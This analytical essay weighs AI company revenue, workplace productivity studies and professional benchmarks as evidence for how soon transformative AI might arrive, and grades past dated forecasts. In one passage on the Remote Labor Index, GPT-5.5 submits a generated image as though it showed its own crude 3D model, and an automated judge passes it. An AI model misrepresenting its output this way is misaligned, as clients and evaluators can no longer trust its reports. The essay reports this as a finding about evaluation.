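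Investors' money can also reach Anthropic's revenue less directly. Microsoft, a shareholder and supplier, also buys Claude. Software startups may pay for Claude with venture capital that their own sales couldn't replace. Suppliers' guarantees also help Anthropic expand. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* describes financing in which Broadcom and Google agree to absorb part of the losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data-centre company, stops paying. Lenders then charge less, and Anthropic can offer its customers more capacity than it could have financed alone. The resulting sales are real, but companies that profit from the spending bear part of the risk.

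Subsidised prices inflate revenue less than they appear to. Free users add to OpenAI's costs and bring in some advertising revenue. Subsidies inflate sales to paying customers only if those customers pay less than it costs to serve them, and Epoch AI's figures for GPT-5 suggested that as a group they paid about three times that cost. Some heavy users on fixed monthly plans surely cost more than they pay, and some of them would leave if prices rose.

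Dependence on a few customers is more serious. Two customers each provided 12% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, the five largest customers together provided about 25%, and none provided more than 10%.

Two customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, but Anthropic hasn't named them. *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026) reports that some investors guessed they were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, two programming tools. If the investors were right, that revenue came from companies that resold Anthropic's models to programmers, and it depended on whether those programmers kept paying. Anthropic could also lose much of that business to a better or cheaper rival, because both tools let users choose among models from several developers.

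Programming is also the largest source of Anthropic's sales overall. Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day* says that much of its revenue comes from customers using its models to write code. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) says Claude Code has 54% of the business market for AI programming and warns that Anthropic's revenue base would narrow if that market stopped growing. Patel made an exception for programming when he wrote that AI was providing little value. Comparing revenue with all knowledge workers' pay therefore overstates how widely useful the models are, because revenue from one occupation counts the same as revenue from many.

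The number of customers has grown quickly, which weakens the objection about concentration but not the one about programming. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each spent at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. About 250 spent at least $10 million.

### Electric motors and the slow spread of useful things

Firms might buy little AI because they are slow to change, even if the models could do much more. The usual precedent is electricity. The economic historian Paul David described it in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), when economists were puzzled that computers had raised productivity so little.

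Edison opened generating stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to supply half. Manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the spread of electric motors.

Factory owners had reasons to delay electrification. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Many owners first replaced the engine with one electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved little. The larger gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories, arrange the machines in the order of the work, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Few owners would tear down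 a working factory for this, so much of the change came only when old factories wore out or new industries built their own.

Someone who judged electric motors by their sales in 1899 would have badly underestimated them. Sales were low partly out of habit, but also partly because the product wasn't yet good enough for most factories. Electricity was expensive at first, and over the following decades it got cheaper and the motors got better.

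*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why productivity can look poor during such a period. A firm that adopts a new technology invests time and money in training people and redesigning its work. Statisticians mostly don't count what these investments create as output, so they understate productivity growth at first. Later the firm benefits from its new way of working, which the statistics don't count as an input, so they overstate growth. After adjusting for such investments related to computer hardware and software, the three economists found that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures showed.

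The J-curve is a poor explanation for low AI revenue, though people often cite it to explain why AI has had little economic effect. Firms in the early part of the curve have already bought the technology and are learning to use it, so the theory predicts rising sales for vendors alongside disappointing productivity for their customers. David's account, by contrast, could explain low sales, because it describes owners who hadn't yet bought the motors.

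The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of firms whether they use AI. The share that said they had used it to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks rose from about 4% in September 2023 to about 10% in the autumn of 2025. The Bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or accounting, and the share was about 18% around the end of the year. Most of the jump from 10% to 18% came from the new wording, so treating the two series as one would overstate the growth in adoption.

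Most American firms told the Census Bureau at the end of 2025 that they didn't use AI, but many executives of large companies say they depend on it. ITPro cites a poll of 500 American executives by Zapier, which sells automation software, in which 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut down the next day. The Census figure counts every firm equally, and most firms are tiny, while such polls tend to reach larger ones. The Census figure also counts a firm that asks a chatbot for a slogan the same as one that spends $10 million a year on AI.

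Anthropic's sales suggest that how much each firm spends has mattered more to AI revenue than how many firms buy. Its quarterly revenue grew twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while customers who were already buying a year earlier increased their spending about ninefold. If the company calculates the ninefold figure in the usual way, those customers account for roughly three-quarters of its present sales. They drove most of the growth by giving AI more work. Factory owners, by contrast, had to rebuild before they could benefit much from electricity.

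### Hiring an AI worker

Patel would answer that motors are the wrong comparison. A firm has to reorganise itself around a machine, but an AI able to do a whole job could take over an existing job and learn it as a new employee does. American employers hire about five million people a month, so in a year they hire more than a third as many people as they employ. If AI workers filled only ordinary vacancies, they could spread through much of the economy within a few years without anyone losing a job. Office jobs turn over more slowly than jobs in shops and restaurants, but a lag of four decades would still be very hard to explain.

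The comparison with skilled immigrants, which Patel takes from Steven Byrnes, supports his argument less than it seems to. The economist Barry Chiswick found in 1978 that immigrant men in the United States at first earned less than native-born men with similar schooling, and took more than a decade to catch up. They had to learn local customs, build a reputation and get their qualifications recognised. An AI might learn customs in minutes, but it can't hold a licence to practise medicine or be sued for negligence, and in some professions the law would have to change before it could work alone. Still, most knowledge work doesn't require a licence, so these obstacles can't explain a 28-fold gap.

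Programming is a partial test of how fast firms can adopt AI that works. Claude Code went on general sale in mid-2025 and reached $1 billion in annualised revenue within six months, according to Futurum, and $2.5 billion by February 2026. Companies that took decades to replace old computer systems bought it almost immediately, so it is hard to blame low sales of AI for other work mainly on slow institutions.

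Programmers are unusually easy customers, though. They like new tools, their work is already digital, and they can run a program to see whether it works. Claude Code also suggests that a capable model may need a good product before it earns much. GitHub Copilot already offered Claude to programmers in 2024, according to 程, but Anthropic's total annualised revenue was only $1 billion that December. Claude Code, which lets the model read files, run tests and correct its own mistakes, reached that rate by itself within six months of its release, though the models had also improved in the meantime. Lawyers and accountants may not have an equivalent yet, in which case low sales to them would partly reflect missing products and be weaker evidence that the models lack capability.

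Patel's argument is strong for an AI that can do a whole job but weak for one that can do only most of it. If a model can do 19 of a job's 20 tasks, the employer still needs a person for the last one and has to reorganise the work between them, which brings back the delays that David described. A related effect is that one bad step can ruin a whole product. Economists call this O-ring production, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Suppose a project has 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes 36% of projects. A model that is right 99% of the time completes 82%, and one that is right 99.9% of the time completes 98%. A customer might pay little for the first model and a great deal for the last, even though the two would be hard to tell apart on any single step.

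Low revenue is strong evidence that no AI now on sale can replace most knowledge workers. It is much weaker evidence about how far away such an AI is, because a model that needs one more improvement to get there and a model that needs ten could both sell modestly today.

### Counting both the level and the growth

Patel judged the models' capability by AI companies' revenue, so the growth in revenue since then is also evidence about capability. He expected AI companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030. If the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic only doubles each year from its third-quarter level, it will pass $200 billion in the summer of 2027. The thousandfold gap of December 2025 fell to 280-fold within about eight months. If the original gap was a sign that models lacked essential abilities, its fall is a sign that they had gained some, or that the missing ones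 mattered less to customers than the gap had suggested.

An example with invented numbers can show how much this might matter. Suppose that in December 2025 someone thought transformative AI had a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2031. They thought revenue had a 50% chance of at least tripling within a year if transformative AI was going to arrive by that date, and a 25% chance if it wasn't. Tripling should raise their estimate to 33%, and failure to triple should lower it to 14%. Combined revenue had more than tripled by the third quarter of 2026. It would be inconsistent for them to stay at 20% after that growth if they would have dropped to 14% without it.

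Someone could reasonably change their estimate by less than this example suggests. Much of the growth came from one occupation, and a useful programming tool could sell very well even if transformative AI were decades away. A person who believes this might have put the chance of revenue tripling without transformative AI at 40% instead of 25%, in which case their estimate would rise only to about 24%. A weak year would also be less informative, because failure to triple would lower their estimate only to about 17%.

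The requirement also applies to people who expect transformative AI soon. Many of them explained low sales in 2025 by slow adoption, shortages or falling prices. If those obstacles made low revenue uninformative, then a rise in revenue may only mean that firms caught up with what older models could already do, or that more chips arrived. Anyone who cites Anthropic's growth as evidence that AI is improving rapidly assumes that customers respond to ability fairly quickly, and should therefore accept that a gap of 28, even at a tenth of the wage, means the models of 2026 still can't do most of what people are paid to do.

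## How far performance at work falls short of what was promised

Weak sales could mean that a model does poor work or that few firms have learned to use it. Studies of AI at work can help separate these explanations, because researchers can time a job or ask whether a client would accept the result. AI companies have long told customers that their models can do much of an employee's work, and most of these studies find that the models do considerably less. But the two studies people cite most often as proof of failure date from 2025, and neither is good evidence about the models of late 2026.

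### The 95% of company pilots

*The GenAI Divide*, a report from the MIT Media Lab's NANDA research project, opens with the claim that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" on generative AI, although companies had invested $30–40 billion in it. According to PPC Land, the researchers examined more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviewed people at 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The report came out in July 2025, so the projects used models from the first half of that year or earlier.

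Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025) quotes a narrower version of the claim: 5% of integrated pilots were "extracting millions in value", and the vast majority had no measurable effect on profit and loss. A pilot that saved a company $200,000 wouldn't be extracting millions, and one whose savings nobody tracked would have no measurable effect, but neither would have a return of zero. Most companies would struggle to find the effect of any single small project in their accounts.

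The 5% is a share of all organisations, not just those that ran pilots. The report found that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully put one to use, so about one in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded. A tool counted as a success if users or executives said it had made a marked and lasting difference to productivity or profit, so the result depends on self-reports. Many more organisations, about 40%, had put general chatbots such as ChatGPT to use.

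The sample is also small, at 52 organisations, so the 5% is only two or three of them. NANDA had some incentive to find that existing tools failed, because it develops infrastructure for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software themselves) and its report recommends agents as the remedy.

The report attributes the failures to the tools, most of which couldn't retain feedback or adapt to their context. This is close to what Dwarkesh Patel thinks models lack. It supports his view that the models are missing an ability over the view that organisations are just slow, but only weakly, because a manager whose project has failed may find it easier to blame the tool.

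### The developers who thought they were faster

METR's 2025 trial is a much better study. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes how 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

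The programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut that time by 20%. Their tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

Because of the random assignment, the result is credible for these people on these tasks. But someone who has known a mature project for five years has less to gain from AI than most programmers, and the participants had only moderate experience with AI tools. The confidence interval ran from 2% to 39% more time, so the true slowdown may have been small. The participants also misjudged the effect by about 39 percentage points, which is the finding that has held up best. It is a reason to distrust any survey that asks people how much AI helps them, including the polls in which Anthropic's staff put their gain at about twelvefold.

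METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. It recruited 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns that posts are citing this work as proof of an 18% productivity boost, although METR considers the data unreliable.

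METR distrusts the data because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

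An experiment can miss a large gain if developers hold back the tasks that AI would speed up most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. If AI would cut three of them to two hours each and make no difference to the other seven, it would save 24 hours out of 100. But if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the experiment, the results will show no saving.

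*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the data, gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. It estimates a speed-up of 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. So the tasks that people withheld probably would have shown larger gains, but even where developers expected a big saving, the measured one was modest.

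METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 19% slowdown therefore shouldn't be used to describe current tools, but the second experiment didn't produce a reliable estimate to replace it.

### Giving AI paid work

Other researchers give AI the whole job instead of measuring how much it helps people. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The projects include 3D product models, architectural plans, animated advertisements and data analysis. On average, a project took the professional 28.9 hours (the median was 11.5) and cost $633. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work.

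When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, or six of the 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, or about 38 projects, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder earlier reported 16.1% for Fable 5, when evaluators had judged only 218 of its projects. Fable 5 led the ranking in a July 2026 copy of Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so 15.8% probably understates what AI could do by November.

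The ranking has no confidence intervals. With 240 projects, sampling error would put Fable 5's true rate between 12% and 21%, and the true rate of the best agent at launch between 1% and 5%. So the improvement is real, but many smaller differences in the ranking amount to only a few projects.

Some of the improvement came from better testing conditions. In the first tests, models had one hour per project, little relevant software and a budget of $30. The three newest models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150, compared with $50 for the other two. However, Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75% after an earlier round of improvements to the time limit and software, so better conditions can't explain all of the improvement.

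The budget helps explain why a score of 15.8% doesn't yet lead to many sales. If Fable 5 used its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average of $633 that clients paid a person for the work. Someone would also have to check which results were acceptable. A company that knew in advance which projects suited AI would pay far less per acceptable result.

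AI looks much better on GDPval, a test that OpenAI developed. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to American output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or writing up an insurance investigation. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer.

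TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives launch scores of 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, 38.8% for GPT-5 and 12.4% for GPT-4o. These scores appear to include ties, though TechRadar calls them win rates. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, that by February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of its comparisons and tied another 14%.

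OpenAI's later models are harder to assess. The company reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra (EconoTimes, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* described an internal successor, GDPval v2, which uses longer workflows from real projects. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but the announcement doesn't give either model's score. The gain could be from 20% to 26%, which would leave most of the work undone, or from 80% to 86%, which would not. OpenAI is also testing its own products, though it did publish the original GDPval results when a rival's model came first.

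| Test | Tasks | Average time for a person | Top score at launch | Later top score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remote Labor Index | Complete freelance projects, mostly visual | 29 hours | 2.5%, October 2025 | 15.8%, mid-2026 |
| GDPval | Office tasks from 44 occupations | 7 hours | 47.6%, autumn 2025 | 74%, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and legal tasks | 2 hours | – | 30%, February 2026 |

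### Why the tests disagree

Task length can't be the main reason for the difference. APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor, has the shortest tasks of the three, yet in February models did much worse on it than on GDPval.

The type of output matters more. Most GDPval tasks require text, spreadsheets or slides. Mazeika and colleagues needed work that evaluators could inspect in a web browser, which favoured images, video and 3D models. AI is generally weaker at these than at text. They left out some work that AI does well, such as programming the parts of a website that visitors don't see. They also left out work that requires talking to clients, so the index probably overstates AI's performance in that respect.

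The available tools also suited GDPval's tasks better than those in the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and Fusion 360, which professionals use for images and product design, don't run on the Linux computers in the Remote Labor Index, so models had to work with less capable free programs.

Each Remote Labor Index project is also a complete commission that a client once paid for, and one bad file can make the whole project fail, whereas GDPval's professionals wrote tasks that fit into a single request. In early tests on the Remote Labor Index, evaluators found amateurish quality in 45.6% of failures and missing or unfinished parts in 35.7%. A client won't accept a video that stops halfway, even though someone comparing two memos may prefer the AI's for its clarity.

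The 74% and 15.8% figures can both be right. The first is more relevant to an accountant and the second to an animator. Which matters more for the date of transformative AI depends on how such AI would arrive. To do most paid work, AI would have to handle visual and physical design. Automating a laboratory's own research mostly requires programming and analysis, so poor 3D rings and bathroom plans are little evidence that this is far off.

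Human evaluators are essential for judging these projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models, and its verdicts on those models matched the human ones overall. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators had passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it showed that model. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the mismatch, and AI agents still operate 3D software badly.

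### More code and the same share of firms with higher earnings

Tests of whole jobs don't show what happens when firms use AI alongside their staff. Programming offers the most evidence on this. In a 2026 study of 802 developers, He and colleagues found about twice as many pull requests (sets of changes submitted for others to review and add to a project) with AI. This result isn't directly comparable with METR's first trial, which seemed to show the opposite, because METR timed tasks that developers had defined beforehand. Developers can submit twice as many pull requests because they work faster, because each one is smaller, or because they make changes they would once have skipped.

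Epoch AI tried to account for the size of code changes. It examined OpenAI's public repository for Codex, the company's programming agent, and asked three AI models how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. The estimates come from AI models, though, and OpenAI's engineers are probably among the most skilled users of AI.

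The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match. Releases are a better measure of value than coding activity, since nobody outside a company benefits from code it hasn't released, and downloads are better still. Delay may explain part of the difference, because a release can come months after the programming.

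The effect on company profits is even harder to see. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their earnings before interest and taxes, the same share as a year earlier. Over that year, the share of large firms expanding their use of AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. The survey is the closest thing to an update of MIT NANDA's 5% figure, but the two results aren't directly comparable because they come from different questions put to different people.

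An unchanged share is disappointing after a year of much better models, but it is limited evidence. A firm that saved $1 million last year and $100 million this year counts the same both times, so the total effect could have grown a great deal. And when all the firms in an industry become more efficient, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, so AI could be valuable without raising anyone's earnings. Executives' answers are also opinions, and METR's trial showed that people's opinions about how AI affects their work can be wrong.

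### Messy jobs

In the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents, the model receives one complete set of instructions, works alone and hands in the result. An employee has to find out what the client really wants, ask when something is unclear, and know that the finance department rejects reports in a certain format. Models in the first two tests also get only the files they need. Brand and Burnham think even very high scores would therefore not mean AI could take over whole professions. They expect people to spend more of their time delegating work and checking it, as programmers already do.

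APEX-Agents comes closer to an ordinary office, because its designers filled the folders with duplicates, half-finished work and documents about unrelated clients. That may be one reason the top score was 30% on its two-hour tasks but 74% on GDPval's seven-hour ones. But the designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the clutter.

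Better models would remove much of this problem. A model that asked good questions, ignored irrelevant files and remembered last month's corrections could handle most of what makes a job messy. Some difficulty would remain, because a company would still have to give the model access to its records, and some of what employees know isn't written down.

### Small errors in long jobs

In O-ring production, one bad step ruins the whole product, so longer jobs are more likely to fail. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% per step the chance is about 90%, and at 95% it is less than 1%.

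The length of job a model can complete at a given success rate is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Noticing and fixing a mistake helps as much as avoiding it, so a model that errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of its errors does as well as one that errs on 0.1% and repairs none.

Two recent results suggest how much reliability still matters. On the 122 professional tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leading model scored 77.4% with partial credit but fully passed only 45.9% of the tasks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions in a financial analysis test correctly on all five attempts. If all the questions were equally hard, that would mean about 91% on a single attempt, and a firm that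 couldn't tell which 9% of the answers were wrong would have to check all of them.

However, the evidence doesn't fit the arithmetic's assumption that every step is equally risky. If mistakes came at a constant rate, the jobs a model completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, because ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 is 0.32. METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5 were 27 minutes at 80% and 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, a ratio of less than a tenth. On the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Models fail at transcribing music or testing a real-time game, even when a professional would do it quickly, but they finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

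Models fail partly because errors add up and partly because they can't do certain kinds of work at all. Better models would fix the first problem almost by definition. The second is also a limitation of the models, but making them more reliable at what they already do wouldn't fix it.

### The work AI doesn't speed up

Even a perfect programmer can speed up a project only as far as the rest of it allows. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what this implies for Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He used a standard formula from economics. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time on coding, AI multiplies their code by M, and nothing else gets faster, their total output is multiplied by

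U = M^β

If coding is half of the job (β = 0.5), an eightfold increase in code (M = 8) produces only about a 2.8-fold increase in research (U), because the other half of the job limits it.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of everything else. Kwa also checked the case where it can't, so that code and other work have to grow in proportion. Even infinitely fast coding could then only double the amount of code, because it would at most double the time researchers have for the other half of their job. Anthropic's code grew eightfold, so the limit can't be that strict unless much of the new code isn't worth having.

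Part of the eightfold increase in code may come from writing more lines for the same task. In METR's first trial, developers added more lines per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as many. Adjusting for that leaves a 4.4-fold increase in code, and researchers would then be about twice as productive in a version of Kwa's model that separates routine code from important code. People at METR also use AI to write things they wouldn't have made by hand, such as a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on one another. Kwa still thinks the gain from coding agents alone is probably above twofold, but some of his colleagues disagree.

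Research also needs computing power, which faster programming doesn't supply. Using one estimate of how much each contributes, Kwa calculates that a 2.8-fold gain for researchers becomes a 1.8-fold gain for research as a whole. That is close to METR's November estimate, which was based on quite different evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

His formula could also explain the results of Demirer, Musolff and Yang. If coding made up about a quarter of the work behind a release, a 180% increase in coding activity, to 2.8 times the original level, would lead to 30% more releases, which is what they found. The comparison is loose because 180% was their highest estimate, but it shows that the smaller increase in releases doesn't necessarily mean the extra code was bad.

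Better models would remove some of these bottlenecks. They could plan a product and test it, and they could review the code if people trusted their reviews. The Center for AI Safety's experience with its automated judge suggests that this trust would be premature. Other delays would remain after almost any improvement in the models. A drug trial has to wait for patients to recover, a factory takes time to build, and people have limited hours in the day, so they won't use three times as many apps just because programmers can write them. These delays support Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow economic effects.

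### How fast the gap is closing

Someone who can pick the test can show almost any gap between AI and professionals. In November 2026, *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported that the best model scored 12% on a set of valuable and difficult fields such as chip design and biology. (Patel here is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not Dwarkesh Patel.) Two months earlier, GPT-6 Astra had scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating workflows, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. People who design a new benchmark usually want current models to fail it, so a low score at launch is partly their choice.

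Changes in scores on the same test are less open to this problem. On GDPval, OpenAI's scores rose from 12.4% with GPT-4o, released in May 2024, to 74% with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months.

If the second trend continues, the current score will soon be out of date. At about 20 percentage points a year, the index would pass 50% in early 2028 and 90% in early 2030. Progress on many tests is slow at first, fast in the middle and slow at the end, and one way to model this is to multiply the odds of success by the same factor in each period. Those odds rose about sevenfold in eight months. If they kept rising at that rate, the index would pass 50% in early 2027 and 90% that autumn. Both projections are too optimistic to the extent that the early gains came from larger budgets and better software. Two data points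 aren't enough to tell which curve is right, but either would reach 90% before the end of 2031.

The 2.5% score in October 2025 meant that AI was nearly useless for freelance work at the time, but it was weak evidence about 2031. One would expect a low score in 2025 whether AI was going to automate such work by 2030 or by 2050. The two possibilities differ in what should happen next. If models with generous budgets were still near 16% at the end of 2027, early automation of most remote work would be much less likely.

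McKinsey's figure for the share of firms seeing an effect on earnings stayed at 37% over a year in which test results improved quickly. By the same reasoning, that should worry people who expect an early economic transformation more than any single low score. One flat year could just mean that the effect is delayed. But if the share, and the size of the effects behind it, were still flat in 2028 while models passed most professional tests, the obstacle would lie mainly in firms and markets. An AI able to do most of the work could then exist well before 2031 without transforming the economy by that year.

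## How dated claims by AI companies and their critics turned out

AI companies and their critics have often predicted what AI would be able to do by a certain date. The dates let readers check whether a claim came true and, if so, how late. This matters for a forecast that runs to the end of 2031, because a promise for 2027 could come true two years late and still fall well within that period.

People remember the most embarrassing forecasts best, so a list made from memory would make forecasters look worse than they are. To avoid this, the table below includes only claims with a named source, a deadline and a possible result that would prove them false. This rule also excludes some flattering claims, such as Amodei's 2019 prediction that AI models would earn billions within five years, because the source is his own recollection in 2025. Gary Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting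 a Wall* is excluded because it set no deadline.

The table includes only claims that somebody noticed, so it still isn't a random sample. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* grades a wider but equally informal collection of twelve forecasts about 2025. Nine expected fast progress or dramatic effects, and she judged none of them correct, though one came close. Two expected AI to fall short. One of these was right, and the other, her own, was wrong. She warns that people who make striking forecasts about the next year tend to expect the most from AI. Sarma and colleagues also note that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show how well calibrated its forecasters are.

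| Claim | Made | Due | Outcome by November 2026 | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinton: AI will do better than radiologists | 2016 | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | True of some image-reading tasks, not of the job | At least 5 years |
| Musk: a Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York | October 2016 | End of 2017 | An owner reported a similar trip in late 2025, while supervising the car | 8 years |
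| Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis | April 2019 | 2020 | Still a small fleet at the start of 2026 | Over 5 years so far |
| Superforecasters: AI wins gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2022 | 2035 | Happened in July 2025 | 10 years early |
| Amodei: in an hour's talk, AI will be hard to tell from an educated person | 2023 | 2026 | Met, according to his interviewer | None |
| Musk: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | 2024 | 2025 | Not met | Nearly a year so far |
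| Altman: AI agents may join the workforce and change companies' output | January 2025 | 2025 | Partly true of programming | Unclear |
| Marcus: no system will do more than four of ten set tasks | 2025 | End of 2025 | Correct | None |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" will emerge | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Not met yet | Falling due |
| Amodei: AI will write 90% of the code | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Reported at Anthropic by November 2026 | About 14 months, for Anthropic alone |
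| Altman: GPT-5 will come out in a few months | April 2025 | Mid-2025 | Released in August 2025 | None |
| Schrittwieser of Anthropic: models will work alone for eight hours | 2025 | Mid-2026 | Met at a 50% success rate, not at 80% | None, or overdue |
| OpenAI: an automated research intern | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measure | None |

### Ninety percent of whose code?

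Amodei made his best-known forecast in March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He thought AI would be writing "90 percent of the code" in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't say whose code he meant. The next month, Google's chief executive put AI's share of the company's new code at over 30%, and Microsoft's chief executive gave a figure of 20% to 30% for some of its projects. The industry-wide share did not come close to 90% by September.

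In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, Amodei said his forecast had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers. Taylor judged it false in the relevant sense, because the number of lines AI writes isn't what matters.

Anthropic's published figures don't quite support Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months. *When AI builds itself* says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. If the share was only a little over 80% eight months after the deadline, Anthropic can have reached 90% on time only by a looser count, such as one that covers certain teams or includes code that nobody merged. Infobae reported a share of 90% in November 2026. By that measure, Anthropic took about 20 months to reach 90%, even though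 it uses AI for programming more than almost any other company.

He has a better defence against the charge that he predicted the end of programming jobs. In the original conversation, he said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, and that AI would make them more productive for a while. He expected AI to take over those tasks eventually, but gave no date.

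Even if Amodei's prediction had come true on time, it would have shown little about how close transformative AI was. In the 2026 interview he estimated that coding models sped up Anthropic's overall work by 15–20%, up from 5% six months earlier, even though by his account AI was already writing 90% of the company's code. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate a programmer's instructions into machine code, also write all the lines, and Amodei agreed that 90% was "a very weak criterion".

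### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic (2025) sent the White House its advice on AI policy on 6 March 2025. In its summary of that advice, Anthropic said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and described such a system as able to:

- match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines
- use every interface available to a person doing digital work
- reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or even weeks
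- control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections

Models partly have some of the capabilities Anthropic forecast. They can complete some tasks that would take a person two working days, but their top score on the Remote Labor Index is 15.8%, so they are far from being able to do any given remote job. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei argued for gaining "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, so he evidently didn't think they had reached them. The forecast has a few months left and probably won't come true in full.

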